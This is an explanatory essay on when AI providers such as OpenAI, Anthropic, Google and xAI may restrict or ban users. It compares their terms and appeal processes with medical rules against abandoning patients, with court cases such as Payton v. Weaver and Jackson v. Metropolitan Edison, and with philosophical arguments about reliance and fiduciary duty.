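# When an AI provider may cut off a user, and what process it owes

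## How AI providers restrict and end access

Most people who use an advanced AI model reach it through an account with the company that runs it. That company can monitor how they use the account and can restrict, interrupt or end their access. It may act because of fraud, threats of violence or attempts to get around safety measures, or because someone failed an age check or signed up from a country the company does not serve. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, banned 11.4 million accounts in the first six months of 2026.

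For many people such a ban is a nuisance, and they open an account with another provider. Others lose stored work, a tool their job depends on, or something they talk to every day. Law partly determines when a company may ban someone and what warning, explanation, review or help leaving it owes them, but these are largely ethical questions.

A provider is a company that runs an AI model and controls access to it, such as Anthropic or OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. An operator is a business that builds a product, such as a tutoring app, on a provider's model. Users are the people who type the questions, whether directly to a provider's model or through an operator's product.

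### From flag to appeal

A cut-off usually begins with software. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), a post on how the company deals with violence, describes the process. Automated systems scan what users write and do. Some are classifiers, programs trained to sort text into categories such as "threat" or "harmless question". Others use hash-matching, which compares files with the digital fingerprints of known illegal material. When a system flags something, trained staff read the exchange along with the surrounding conversation and review the user's behavior over time, because software can detect a worrying signal but miss the intent behind it. The staff may dismiss the flag, pass the case up for closer review, or find a violation. If a violation warrants a ban, OpenAI aims to revoke access immediately. It may also ban the person's other accounts and try to stop them from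 opening new ones. The user can appeal. If a conversation indicates an imminent and credible risk of harm to other people, the company notifies the police.

OpenAI's general enforcement page, *Transparency & content moderation*, commits the company to less than the procedure for violence does. The general process also starts with reports from users and outsiders, but staff "may review" flagged content. In choosing a measure, OpenAI considers what the law requires, how severe the violation was and whether the user has earlier violations.

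Providers sometimes apply a fixed rule without weighing the individual case. OpenAI gives customers in Italy 60 days to complete an age check, then disables the account until they do. Anthropic bases its warnings to customers who connect their own software to its models on thresholds of rule-breaking across the whole account, according to its support page.

Providers differ in how they notify users. Under its *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, Google will notify a user in the product, by email or both after confirming a violation. OpenAI says only that it "may notify" the user with details and reasons. Its help page on deactivated accounts tells users to appeal through the link in the email they received, but gives another route for those who lost access and got no email. The company evidently expects some users to find out when they fail to log in. A banned Anthropic user can still log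 in, but sees a screen with an appeal form instead of the product.

At all three companies, users who appeal are asking the company to review its own decision. OpenAI asks for account details, any relevant context and the dates of any suspected account takeover. It promises to respond "as promptly as possible." Anthropic promises to reply as soon as it can but warns that replies are slower than usual. Neither gives a deadline on these pages. If the appeal succeeds, OpenAI reverses the measure.

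### The measures, from mild to severe

Companies use "suspended", "disabled", "deactivated", "terminated" and "banned" loosely, sometimes two or three of them for the same state of affairs. The differences that matter are how much access remains and whether the loss has an end. A restriction narrows what a user can do while some access remains. A suspension takes access away for a time or until a review is complete. A ban takes it away with no end date. In rough order of severity, the measures are:

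1. Refusal: the model declines a request, or the system blocks the reply, and everything else works as before.
2. Warning: the provider tells the user that their use may break a rule and what may follow.
3. Limit on sharing: the user keeps the conversation but cannot share it, or a chatbot they built disappears from public listings.
4. Limit on features: some functions stop working, or the safeguards tighten, for this user.
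5. Suspension: the user loses the whole service for a time, for example while the provider checks whether a thief has taken over the account.
6. Ban on the account: the user loses the service with no date of return.
7. Ban on the person: the provider also closes the user's other accounts and tries to block new ones.

According to OpenAI's *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals*, the company typically responds to problematic content with a warning or a blocked reply, and reserves bans for "egregious behavior" in a very limited set of circumstances. By contrast, the *Terms of Service* of xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, exclude anyone the company has previously removed, so on their face they make every removal a ban on the person.

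The order is only rough, because the same measure harms some people more than others. A week's suspension can do more damage to someone who works with the system all day than a ban does to someone with a spare account. The harm also depends on what else the account gives access to. Google reserves the right to suspend a user from one product or from the entire Google Accounts system, and a person suspended from the entire system may lose email and stored files along with the AI. Anthropic limits the loss somewhat by letting banned individual users delete their accounts and export their data without asking the company, although the type of violation may restrict what they can export.

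### Who can cut off whom

A provider can cut off its own users directly, and this is the case most people have in mind. Operators complicate it.

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, the contract for businesses that build on Claude, allow the company to suspend an operator if it reasonably believes that the operator "or any User" is breaking the rules. If one of a tutoring app's ten thousand pupils used it to write malware, that clause would allow Anthropic to suspend the app for all of them. The contract requires Anthropic to make reasonable efforts to notify the operator in writing, but not to notify the pupils, who will learn the reason only if the operator tells them.

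OpenAI set out a more selective procedure in the May 2025 version of its agreement with business customers. If an operator's user breaks the agreement, OpenAI may ask the operator to suspend or terminate that user's account, and may do so itself if the operator does not act promptly. OpenAI can also suspend the operator, but in a security emergency it must make reasonable efforts to keep the suspension narrow. In the tutoring case, this procedure would favor removing only the one pupil.

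Operators can remove their own users without the provider's involvement. Under OpenAI's *Service terms*, the administrators of a workplace or university account may be able to suspend or remove its members. If someone opens a personal ChatGPT account with a work email address, OpenAI may move it into the employer's business account, and the employer can then restrict or remove access. People who build a custom version of ChatGPT, which OpenAI calls a GPT, can withdraw it at any time without notifying its users.

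A user can lose access because of someone else's conduct or decision. For example, according to Anthropic's support page, a person whose own account is in good standing can request a review of their organization's case if Anthropic has put the organization on hold.

### Three kinds of reason

The most familiar ground for restricting or ending access is that the user broke the provider's rules or the law. This covers grave misuse and also conduct that hurts nobody in particular, such as sharing a password. Because this ground concerns what the user has already done, the natural defense is to deny doing it or to dispute what the rule means.

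A provider may restrict or end a user's access because the user may harm someone else, even if the user has not spelled out a plan. OpenAI's reviewers allow for the possibility that a person planning violence never states the target, means and timing in a conversation.

Unsafe reliance is use that harms or endangers the user by fostering dependence or delusion or by replacing care, whether or not it breaks a rule. For example, a man may stop taking his medication because long conversations with a chatbot have persuaded him that he is well. He may have broken no rule and threatened no one. A provider that intervenes does so to protect him, and it must consider that losing the chatbot might make him worse.

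All three grounds can apply to one person. If the same man comes to believe that his neighbor is poisoning him and starts asking how to get into the neighbor's house, he is relying on the system unsafely, endangering someone else and probably breaching the usage policy. It still helps to distinguish the grounds, because a measure that suits one may be useless or cruel under another. For example, a ban may deny a violent person a tool, but it does not treat a delusion.

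OpenAI's and Anthropic's consumer terms do not name unsafe reliance as a ground for termination. General wording can still cover it, as in Google's general terms, where a rule against harming "others or yourself" makes harm to oneself a breach. OpenAI's help page on deactivation lists "Violence and self-harm" as a single item among common violations, without distinguishing a user who promotes self-harm from one who is in despair. Yet OpenAI's post on community safety does not include a ban among the company's responses to users in distress. According to the post, ChatGPT shows local crisis resources, encourages the person to contact a professional or someone they trust, and in the most serious cases directs them to emergency help. Parents who have linked their account to a teenager's may get an alert.

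Some restrictions rest on none of the three. OpenAI uses software to predict a user's age, and its *UK Online Safety Act* page explains that this can lead to extra safeguards and limits on features. A user can therefore be restricted for seeming young, without any misconduct.

Shutting down a whole product differs from banning a user because the company doesn't single out or accuse anyone. A banned user may be upset at the accusation as much as at the loss, and it is hard to tell the two apart. Distress after a shutdown is therefore better evidence of how the loss itself affects people.

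### What the terms reserve to the provider

Users who open an account accept terms that give the provider wide powers. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which apply outside Europe, allow the company to suspend or terminate access if it determines that the user breached the rules, that the law requires it, or that the person's use "could cause risk or harm to OpenAI, our users, or anyone else". The last ground is very broad because "could" sets a low bar and "our users" includes the account holder. It would therefore cover unsafe reliance, although OpenAI does not mention it. Users can appeal. OpenAI promises advance notice to people whose free accounts have been inactive for a year, and to everyone if it discontinues the service, but not to users it accuses of misconduct.

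Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service*, in force since October 2025, let the company suspend or terminate access at any time and without notice if it believes the user has breached them. Dangerous conduct is treated as a breach rather than a separate ground, because the terms forbid anything Anthropic reasonably believes exposes the company, its users or third parties to "detriment of any type". A subscriber who loses access for a violation gets no refund. Anthropic may also end a subscription for any other reason, but then refunds the unused part if the user bought it on the company's website.

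xAI and Google claim more. xAI may withdraw access for business, financial or legal reasons, "or no reason where permitted by applicable law". Google reserves the right to terminate an account at any time, for any reason, with or without notice, a power that sits awkwardly beside the notice and appeal it offers under its AI policy. The policy describes how the company means to behave; the reservation keeps it free to behave otherwise.

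A user who thinks a company has used these powers wrongly can recover little by suing. Outside Europe, OpenAI limits its liability to $100 or what the user paid for the service over the previous twelve months, whichever is greater, and requires private arbitration for most disputes unless the user opts out in time. Anthropic's general consumer terms set a similar limit, based on six months of payments, and require disputes to go to the courts of San Francisco. A user with a free account can recover at most $100 under these terms, though local law may override some of them.

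Europeans get better terms from the same companies. OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use* keep the same grounds but require the company to act "reasonably and objectively". Before terminating an account, OpenAI must make reasonable efforts to warn the user so they can export their data, unless a warning would be inappropriate, harmful or illegal. Users can take disputes to their local courts. Anthropic's terms for the United Kingdom allow it to cut someone off without notice only for a material breach, a legal obligation or an urgent security reason. It gives subscribers 30 days' notice if it ends the subscription for another reason, and it acknowledges that a user may sue over a suspension that breaks the terms.

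Consumer law probably explains the difference. The companies have already accepted advance notice and an objective standard for a large share of their users, which weakens the claim that these are unworkable for services of this size. But the exceptions are broad enough that a company could rely on them in most cases of suspected misuse.

Businesses also get better terms than consumers. Anthropic must give an operator 30 days' notice before terminating the contract for a material breach. The notice must describe the breach, and the operator has those 30 days to fix it, although Anthropic can suspend its access sooner.

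### Three older bodies of thought

The terms define what a company may do under its contract, not what it ought to do. People in other fields have faced parts of that question for much longer.

Due process is the set of steps a government must take before it deprives someone of liberty, property or another protected interest. Typically, it must tell the person what the charge is, hear their answer, and leave the decision to someone without a stake in it. In American constitutional law, this duty generally binds the state and not private companies, so a banned user cannot simply invoke it. But any provider that bans people at scale must decide, as courts have had to, how much procedure a decision deserves, given what the person stands to lose, how often the decision-maker gets it wrong, and how much of a burden extra steps would be.

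The duty to give emergency treatment protects people in immediate danger, regardless of what they have done or owe. Doctors can often choose their patients, but they lose much of that freedom in an emergency. A hospital entitled to refuse a man a routine appointment may have to treat him if he arrives bleeding. The parallel case for an AI provider is a suspended user who tries to log in and writes that he is about to kill himself.

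Patient dismissal is a clinician's decision to end the relationship with a patient who still wants or needs care. Medical ethics permits it within limits meant to prevent abandonment, which is ending needed care without adequate notice or a chance to find another clinician. Dismissal raises the question of how one side can properly end a relationship the other depends on. For AI providers, that question is most pressing when a user has broken the rules and would also be badly hurt by losing the service. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic addresses this case separately in its consumer terms.

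## When a doctor may dismiss a patient

Professional rules in the United States mostly govern how a doctor dismisses a patient, while British rules also restrict the reasons for doing so. In both countries, a doctor who simply stops treating a patient is likely to be in the wrong, however badly the patient has behaved.

### The American rule and its basis

The American Medical Association (AMA) is the largest association of doctors in the United States. Its code of ethics, in *1.1.5 Terminating a Patient-Physician Relationship*, requires a doctor who is considering withdrawing to notify the patient "long enough in advance to permit the patient to secure another physician", and to help transfer the patient's care when that is appropriate. Doctors should also tell patients at the outset about anything foreseeable that might interrupt their care, such as a plan to retire next year.

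These duties rest on what the AMA calls the doctor's fiduciary responsibility. A fiduciary has power over something that matters greatly to another person and must put that person's interests first, as a trustee must when managing a child's inheritance. In the background report to the AMA's *Opinion 1.1.1 Patient-Physician Relationships* (2026), the association's ethics council explains that doctors are fiduciaries because patients are vulnerable and dependent, doctors have the knowledge and resources patients need, and sick people have little choice but to trust doctors to use them well. The council concludes that medical care is not a commodity and that patients are not simply customers, though an AI company might well argue that its own users are simply customers.

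*Right to Choose Patients and Duty Not to Neglect* (Lagay, 2001) traces the AMA's rule back to its first code, of 1847, which warned doctors only against abandoning patients whose disease they judged incurable. The likely worry was that doctors would desert the dying to protect their own reputations. In 1912 the AMA added that doctors were free to choose their patients except in emergencies. But once they had taken a case, they could not withdraw, whatever their reason, without giving the patient enough notice to find another doctor. An AMA pamphlet of 1936 defended the freedom to choose on the ground that patients choose their doctors too. It contrasted doctors with "common carriers" such as railroads, which generally have to serve anyone who pays.

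Before 2016, the AMA's rule said that doctors could withdraw. It also required them to support continuity of care and to notify the patient, relatives or "responsible friends", according to *Termination of the Patient-Physician Relationship*, a medical board's advisory opinion that quotes the earlier wording. In the 2016 revision, the AMA added the fiduciary basis, the early warning about foreseeable interruptions and the help with transfer. It also dropped the express statement that doctors may withdraw, although the rule makes sense only if they may.

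### Abandonment as a legal wrong

Patients can sue a doctor for abandonment. Under California's standard jury instruction, the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 509. Abandonment of Patient* (2023), the patient must show that the doctor withdrew from their care without giving them enough notice to find another practitioner. The claim fails if the patient agreed to the withdrawal or declined further care, or if the doctor had never accepted responsibility for the patient.

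*Terminating the Therapeutic Relationship* (2024), an entry in the online medical reference StatPearls, describes a broadly similar approach to patient abandonment across the states. An abandonment claim requires that the patient still needed medical care when the doctor left and suffered some harm as a result.

The doctor's motive is not part of the California test, and it seldom decides cases elsewhere. According to *Termination of the Physician-Patient Relationship*, a guide from the malpractice insurer NORCAL Group, few patients sue because a doctor dismissed them for an improper reason. In the great majority of cases, the doctor's liability comes from giving too little notice.

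A doctor can have a good reason to dismiss a patient and still lose in court, as in a case the insurer describes in *Immediate Dismissal of a Patient Could Lead to Abandonment Allegation*. An obstetrician dismissed a pregnant woman who had sued his partner and who needed a cerclage, a stitch that holds the cervix closed. Another doctor placed the stitch four days later, but she miscarried and sued over the delay. The court accepted that her earlier lawsuit gave the obstetrician grounds to withdraw, but he still owed her enough notice to get the procedure done in time.

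A doctor may normally stop treating a patient for nonpayment, but not when stopping would put the patient in foreseeable danger. In *Marshall v. Klebanov*, as StatPearls summarizes it, a psychiatrist allegedly refused to see a depressed patient who could not pay, and she killed herself three weeks later. The Supreme Court of New Jersey held that he could be liable for abandonment if he knew or should have known of the risk of suicide, and if ending the relationship kept him from taking precautions against it.

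Thirty days' notice is usual, but it is more a convention than a fixed rule. The Washington Medical Commission's *Terminating the Practitioner-Patient Relationship* (2022), a state policy reaffirmed in March 2026, recommends that doctors keep treating the patient's emergencies and keep their services open to the patient for a reasonable period, and gives 30 days as an example. It makes an exception for patients who have been disruptive or threatening. The California Medical Association's *What is the proper way to terminate the physician-patient relationship?* bases the length of notice on how acute the patient's condition is, how available other care is and whether the patient can afford it. Another StatPearls entry suggests up to 90 days where the patient has no other doctor within reasonable driving distance.

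### Which reasons count, and why doctors should talk first

The AMA's Opinion 1.1.5 does not list acceptable reasons for dismissing a patient. The StatPearls entry on abandonment attributes to the AMA a list that includes repeated failure to follow treatment, threatening behavior and unreasonable failure to pay, but those items do not appear in the opinion. Washington's commission accepts a wide range of reasons: violence, verbal abuse, missed appointments, misuse of prescription drugs and failure to follow a treatment plan. Laws against discrimination still limit a doctor's choice.

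The General Medical Council (GMC), which regulates doctors in the United Kingdom, is stricter. Its guidance *Ending your professional relationship with a patient* allows a doctor to end the relationship over a patient's conduct only in rare circumstances, when trust has broken down so far that the doctor can no longer provide good clinical care. Its examples are violence, threats or abuse, theft and other crime, sexual behavior toward the doctor, and persistently unreasonable conduct. Doctors should not dismiss a patient solely because the patient complained about them or because the treatment uses too many resources. An annex quotes the GMC's general standards, which say that a doctor must not refuse or delay treatment because the patient's own choices contributed to the illness.

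The rule against dismissing patients for complaining matters because the complaint is often about the person who has the power to dismiss them. Without it, patients would have to weigh every complaint against the risk of losing their doctor. American law gives less protection to patients who complain. The obstetrician in the cerclage case could withdraw because his patient had sued his partner, as long as he gave her time to find another doctor.

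Under the British guidance, a doctor should also tell the patient before a dismissal that it is possible and why, try to repair the relationship, and discuss the matter with an experienced colleague or an employer, unless the patient's conduct justifies immediate removal, as violence may. Repair can include setting expectations for the patient's future behavior. If the doctor fears that dismissal could put the patient or someone close to them at risk of significant harm, the doctor must consult a safeguarding lead, the person responsible for protecting vulnerable people.

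Talking with the patient can show that the case for dismissal was wrong. Medical Protection, which supports doctors in legal and disciplinary disputes, suggests in *Removing patients from the practice list* asking whether there was a misunderstanding, whether the behavior is out of character and might come from illness or distress, and whether the practice contributed to the conflict. A patient who shouts at a receptionist may be in pain, or may have waited two hours because someone lost the booking. Sometimes seeing a different doctor at the same practice will solve the problem. The previous British guidance, the GMC's *Ending your professional relationship with a patient* (2013), listed exploring such alternatives as a separate step. The current list, in force since January 2024, does not, though trying to restore the relationship may well involve it.

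In its opinion on disrespectful and prejudiced patients, the American Medical Association also asks doctors to identify treatable conditions that may influence a patient's behavior, and to end the relationship only when the patient will not change behavior that is "within the patient's control". Whatever the cause, staff should defuse or remove a threat to their own safety or that of other patients. A nurse needs protection from a confused patient who throws things, even if the patient may not be to blame. But treatment might resolve the problem for good, while dismissal would probably just move it to another clinic.

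A British doctor who decides to dismiss a patient must tell the patient why, in writing where practical, and must pass on the medical records without delay. If the patient cannot arrange further care, the doctor must make sure that arrangements are in place. The doctor must also keep the record of the dismissal factual, so that it does not unfairly prejudice the patient's treatment elsewhere, and should not dismiss the patient's relatives simply because of what the patient did.

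American authorities disagree about how much a doctor should explain when dismissing a patient. Washington's commission finds no legal requirement to give a reason. The medical board that quoted the older AMA wording recommends a brief explanation, and some writers favor a vague statement that the relationship no longer helps the patient. Vagueness may reduce conflict, and perhaps the doctor's legal risk, but it also leaves the patient unable to correct an error or avoid the same trouble with the next doctor.

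### How practices use the power

Many practices dismiss patients, though only a small share of patients are affected. O’Malley, Swankoski and colleagues (2017), in *Patient Dismissal by Primary Care Practices*, studied whether new payment methods had led doctors to dismiss patients who might cost them money. They surveyed 794 American practices in 2016. Of these, 443 belonged to a Medicare program that tested paying for the value of care instead of its volume, and 351 formed a comparison group. They asked each practice whether, in the past two years, it had told any patient to leave and seek primary care elsewhere.

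MDedge's *Value-based care didn't trigger spikes in patient dismissals* reports that 89% of practices in the value-based care program and 92% of those outside it had dismissed patients. HealthDay's *Nine of ten practices surveyed have dismissed patients* (2017) reports that 67% of practices had dismissed between one and 20 people. The similar rates in the two groups are some evidence against the fear that the new payments would lead practices to cherry-pick patients, though the practices reported their own dismissals.

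Researchers in eastern Massachusetts avoided that problem in a 2021 review. They searched complaint logs, warning flags in electronic records and dismissal letters at 16 primary care clinics, then read the charts. Among 158,192 patients between January 2013 and June 2017, they found 536 formal dismissals, or about eight per 10,000 patients a year. Their results look quite different from the survey's. The table pairs each survey percentage, taken from Daily Briefing's *The 7 top reasons doctors 'fire' patients* (2017), with the closest category in the chart review.

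| Reason | Dismissing practices that gave it, 2017 survey | Share of dismissals, 2021 chart review |
|---|---|---|
| Disruptive or inappropriate behavior | 81% | 22% |
| Breaking rules on pain medicines or controlled substances | 78% | 4% |
| Repeatedly missing appointments | 74% | 38% |
| Not following medical advice | 45% | 3% |
| Breaking payment rules | 39% | not listed |

In the survey column, a practice that dismissed one patient for violence and 15 for missed appointments would count once under each reason, so the survey cannot show which reason accounts for most dismissals. The chart column counts patients, and missed appointments were the most common reason at these clinics. Some clinics had a strict policy of dismissing patients after three missed appointments. The charts seldom recorded why the patient had not come. Only one of the 536 patients was dismissed for sexually inappropriate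 behavior.

Dismissal rates ranged from 4 to 119 per 10,000 patients across the clinics, and two clinics accounted for 43% of all dismissals. Two doctors at one clinic dismissed 97 patients between them. Such wide gaps are hard to explain by patients' conduct alone.

Patients who would have the most trouble finding another doctor seem to have been among the most likely to be dismissed. After adjustment for other characteristics, patients who were out of work because of a disability had about nine times the odds of dismissal of those in full-time jobs. Uninsured patients had about three times the odds of privately insured patients, and Black patients had 1.77 times the odds of white patients. StatPearls takes the racial difference as a sign that discrimination may often underlie these decisions. That may be right, but the study cannot separate prejudice from the effects of a rigid rule. If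 disabled patients miss more appointments because they have trouble getting to the clinic, a three-strikes rule will dismiss more of them even if no one intends it. Whatever the cause, a clinic has to check whom it dismisses to notice the disparity.

The researchers found no new primary care doctor on record for 201 of the 536 patients, or 38%. Some may have found one elsewhere without the network's knowledge, so the number left without a doctor may be lower. The patients generally received letters giving them a deadline, usually 30 days, to find someone else. These letters met the formal duty of notice, but they may not have been enough for many patients.

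### Payton v. Weaver

Notice helps most when another doctor will accept the patient. In *Payton v. Weaver* (Grodin, 1982), a California appeals court had to decide what a doctor owed a patient who might not find another doctor and would die without treatment. The patient, Brenda Payton, was 35, and her kidneys had permanently failed. She needed dialysis, in which a machine removes excess fluid and waste from the blood, two or three times a week. She lived alone on $356 a month and had been addicted to heroin and barbiturates for more than 15 years. John Weaver, a kidney specialist, had treated her since 1975, and she said she thought more highly of him than of anyone except God.

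In December 1978, Weaver wrote to her that he would no longer let her be treated at his outpatient clinic. He cited years of uncooperative behavior, drug use, failure to keep to her diet and prescriptions, and disruption of the clinic's work. Two other hospitals refused to admit her to their regular programs. Weaver kept her alive with emergency dialysis for several months, then gave notice again in April 1979. She sued, and they settled. Weaver agreed to continue treating her if she kept her appointments, stayed off drugs and alcohol, followed her diet and cooperated with staff. She later agreed to attend counseling as well.

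The trial court found that she broke every condition. She bought barbiturates on the street at least twice a week and gained as much as 15 kilograms between sessions. In the 11 months before trial she had 30 emergency hospitalizations, mostly because she had missed appointments. Her conduct also affected other patients, because the clinic typically connected several to one machine. She arrived late and intoxicated, cursed the staff, bothered other patients and demanded that staff disconnect her early. Sometimes she pulled the needle from her leg, and blood spurted out. In March 1980 Weaver gave her notice a third time, with a list of every dialysis provider in San Francisco and the East Bay, and offered to work with her lawyer to find another provider.

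The appeals court ruled for Weaver because he had given Payton sufficient notice and it found no basis for keeping him solely responsible for her welfare. His long efforts also mattered, and the trial judge had credited him with "the patience of Job". The court also ruled for the two hospitals. California's emergency law would entitle Payton to treatment if she arrived in immediate danger, but a lifelong need for dialysis was not itself an emergency, and the law did not require a hospital to treat her permanently because she chose it.

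The duty of notice did not require Weaver to succeed in finding a replacement. He had to give her time and a real chance to look for one, and he did, although two hospitals had already turned her down. That is a sensible limit on what one doctor owes, but it does little to help a patient whom every other provider may refuse for the same good reason.

Grodin suggested that a hospital with a scarce, life-preserving resource, particularly one that takes public money, might resemble a "public service enterprise" that may not turn people away arbitrarily. That would make some hospitals more like railroads, which the AMA had distinguished from doctors in 1936. A single hospital could still refuse a disruptive patient, since it would be unfair to burden it heavily just because she had picked it. But a community's providers might have a collective duty to share difficult patients over time under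 a prearranged plan, and a court might enforce that duty.

The proposal addresses both the unfairness to the single hospital and the danger to the patient. The court acknowledged practical problems, since someone has to run the rota and hospitals do not control every doctor who works in them. It did not apply the proposal, because the record did not show whether these hospitals were the only ones within Payton's reach, and because it held that her present behavior justified refusal by all of them, together or separately. Later courts need not follow the idea of sharing, since the decision did not depend on it.

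Although they did not have to, the judges also considered how Payton might stay alive. The most promising option was a voluntary conservatorship, in which she would agree to let someone else arrange her care, probably in a closed psychiatric facility. They refused to require Weaver to keep treating her until he had arranged a transfer. But an earlier order required him to continue until the appeal ended, so she kept receiving dialysis for more than three years after his first letter.

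### Dialysis rules today

Federal regulations now give American dialysis patients more protection than the ordinary duty of notice. Under the eCFR's *§ 494.180 Condition*, a facility may discharge a patient against their will only if the patient or insurer has stopped paying, the facility is closing, it can no longer meet the patient's documented medical needs, or the patient is so disruptive and abusive that the facility cannot deliver care or operate effectively. Missing sessions or ignoring a diet is not sufficient grounds alone. Under this wording, much of what Weaver complained of in his first letter would not justify a discharge today, although Payton's conduct at the clinic might.

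Before discharging a patient for behavior, a dialysis facility must reassess the patient and record the problem and its attempts to solve it. It must give 30 days' notice to the patient and to the local End-Stage Renal Disease Network, one of the regional bodies that oversee dialysis care for Medicare. The patient's own doctor and the facility's medical director must both sign the order. Staff must contact another facility, try to place the patient there, and document the attempt. They must also notify the state agency that inspects the facility discharging the patient. If a patient poses an immediate and severe threat to others, the facility may use a shorter procedure.

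A facility that discharges a patient over a severe threat must still explain itself afterward. Alliant Health's *IVD Discharge Guide* (2022), which describes involuntary discharge as a last resort, gives facilities 48 hours after the threat to send the network a complete file. Under IPRO's *Dialysis Facility Involuntary Discharge Guidelines* (2024), a network will thoroughly review any facility that reports more than two involuntary discharges or transfers in a month, or three in a quarter, and may recommend that Medicare impose sanctions. Such a review might have caught the two Massachusetts clinics early. The AMA's rule has no equivalent for ordinary primary care.

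These rules partly match Grodin's idea of shared responsibility. The discharging facility must ask other facilities to take the patient, but the regulation does not require any of them to agree. If they all refuse, Quality Insights' *Involuntary Discharge Packet*, a set of instructions from another network, requires the facility to show that its search was extensive, tell the patient where to get acute care, and explain that going without prescribed dialysis can cause fluid overload, congestive heart failure and death.

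## Whether an AI provider has similar duties

A doctor owes a patient notice because the patient needs care that the doctor has agreed to provide. An AI provider agrees to much less when someone opens an account. American law generally lets private businesses choose and drop their customers, so any further duty to a banned user has to come from the contract, consumer law or ethics. Several writers have made arguments, mostly about welfare offices and social networks, that could extend to AI providers.

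### The legal default

The constitutional protections for free speech and due process apply against the government, so a user banned by a private company can invoke them only if the company's conduct counts as the government's. Judges use the state action doctrine to decide when it does.

One of the leading cases closely resembles an account ban. On October 11, 1971, Metropolitan Edison, a private company in Pennsylvania, cut off the electricity of a customer named Ms. Jackson. According to a case summary from Oxford University Press, the company said she had not paid her bills and had tampered with her meter. She sued, claiming a right to adequate notice, a hearing and a chance to pay whatever she owed. In LDF Recollection's *Jackson v. Metropolitan Edison Company Brief for the Petitioner*, her lawyers describe electricity as essential to life and health, and argue that a hearing would prevent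 arbitrary and mistaken cut-offs.

The Supreme Court ruled against her in 1974, by six votes to three. According to Jurman (1976), in *Constitutional Law*, Pennsylvania's connection with the cut-off was not enough to make the company's conduct the state's. The Court reached this result even though Pennsylvania had licensed the company and the company had filed its rule on nonpayment with a state commission. Jackson's argument that the company was a heavily regulated partial monopoly also failed to persuade the Court, according to EBSCO's *Jackson v. Metropolitan Edison Co*.

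Four years later, the Court reached the opposite result for a city-owned utility, holding in Memphis Light, Gas and Water Division v. Craft that it had to tell customers how to dispute a bill before cutting them off. The constitutional rule depends on whether the government is acting, but losing heat harms a family just as much when the utility is private. Jackson's defeat therefore does not settle what a private company ought to do.

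In Manhattan Community Access Corp. v. Halleck (2019), the Court applied the doctrine to a private nonprofit that ran Manhattan's public access television channels. Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Manhattan Community Access Corp. v. Halleck* recounts that the nonprofit suspended two people from all its services and facilities, and that they sued, claiming it had done so because of the content of their film. A private body can become a state actor by performing a function that only governments have traditionally performed, but the two lost because providing a forum for speech is not such a function. Justia's *Manhattan Community Access Corp. v. Halleck* (2019) adds that a government license, contract or monopoly, or extensive regulation, does not make such a body a state actor either. An ordinary AI provider has weaker ties to the state than the power company or the television nonprofit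 had. The Constitution might still apply if officials forced a provider to ban someone, because the decision would then be the government's.

Other law does limit providers. A provider must keep the promises in its terms, and an American court can refuse to enforce a grossly unfair term. Discrimination law also rules out some reasons for refusing service. European law goes further, because under the European Union's Unfair Contract Terms Directive of 1993, a standard term does not bind a consumer if, contrary to good faith, it creates a significant imbalance at the consumer's expense. The directive's list of terms that may be unfair includes one that lets a business end an open-ended contract without reasonable notice even when it has no serious grounds. xAI's claim that it may withdraw access for no reason "where permitted by applicable law" is therefore probably much weaker in France than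 in Texas.

### Reliance and vulnerability

Many philosophers think that people have special duties, beyond those they have to everyone, only if they have taken them on, for example by making a promise. On this view, a provider whose terms let it end the service at any time owes its users only what it promised in those terms and what it owes everyone.

In *Vulnerabilities and Responsibilities* (1985), the political philosopher Robert Goodin rejects this view. He argues that the vulnerability of family, friends and clients creates special responsibilities toward them, even without a voluntary commitment. The essay *The Vulnerability Principle* quotes his rule, from a book of the same year, that people acquire special responsibilities to protect others to the extent that those others are specially vulnerable to, or dependent on, their choices. In this sense, a person is always vulnerable to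 a particular agent and a particular threat. For example, a user may be vulnerable to one company's decision to delete a conversation history but not to any other company's.

According to *Promises and Contracts*, another essay on the book, Goodin argues that even a voluntary promise binds because someone else makes plans around it and will suffer if it fails. A person can invite the same reliance without promising anything. So if a company gives its chatbot a long memory and advertises it as always available, and users arrange their days around it, the company has created much of what makes a promise binding. A termination clause that few users have read does not undo that. Goodin holds that such responsibilities "both precede and constrain any bargain between the parties."

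We can give reliance some weight without accepting Goodin's whole theory. John Stuart Mill, who judged actions by their consequences, thought few hurts were greater than being let down in a time of need by something one habitually relied on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Special Obligations* cites this remark to show that even people who deny any basic special duties can count disappointed expectations as a harm.

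Goodin's principle is too broad. A café owner may know that an elderly customer has nobody else to talk to, but few people would say that the owner must keep the café open for him. *Vulnerability vs. Voluntarism* argues that Goodin overstates his case, because a person's vulnerability may explain why someone should help without explaining why a particular helper must. A lonely man's relatives, neighbors and government could all help him. The AI company has a special duty to him, if it has one, because it encouraged him to rely on its product. The reliance must also be reasonable, or people could impose duties on others just by relying on them. A fraudster who builds a business on stolen accounts, for example, has no claim to keep them.

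Goodin's work on exploitation also suggests a possible remedy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* lists his four conditions under which one side can exploit another's dependence: the relationship is unequal, the weaker side needs a resource, only one particular supplier can fill that need, and the supplier has discretion over whether to provide it. Cockburn (2021), in *Varieties of economic dependence*, explains that Goodin defended welfare rights because they remove this discretion. People with a right to a benefit still depend on the office that pays it, but officials cannot withhold it at their own discretion. By analogy, an AI provider could protect users who depend on it by committing to cut them off only on published grounds and with a fair review, without promising to serve them forever.

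### Information fiduciaries

The AMA's rule on dismissing patients, Opinion 1.1.5, treats doctors as fiduciaries. Jack Balkin, a constitutional scholar at Yale, has argued that many online companies are fiduciaries too, at least for the information they hold. Balkin (2015) starts, much as the AMA does, from the trust that clients must place in professionals whose work they cannot easily check. Online companies also encourage trust while keeping their operations secret, and users cannot tell what will happen to their data. Balkin concludes that these companies owe special duties, though these may be more limited than a doctor's.

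Balkin's argument seems to fit chatbots well, though he was not writing about them, because people tell chatbots about their symptoms, debts and marriages. But his theory concerns information and offers little guidance on when a company may end a relationship. Even a doctor, who has a fiduciary's full duties, may withdraw after giving notice. The theory's clearest consequence for bans is that a company must keep protecting a user's conversations after closing the account. One could extend the duty of loyalty to cover the reason for a ban, so that a company could not remove someone for criticizing it. That would resemble the British rule against dismissing a patient solely for complaining.

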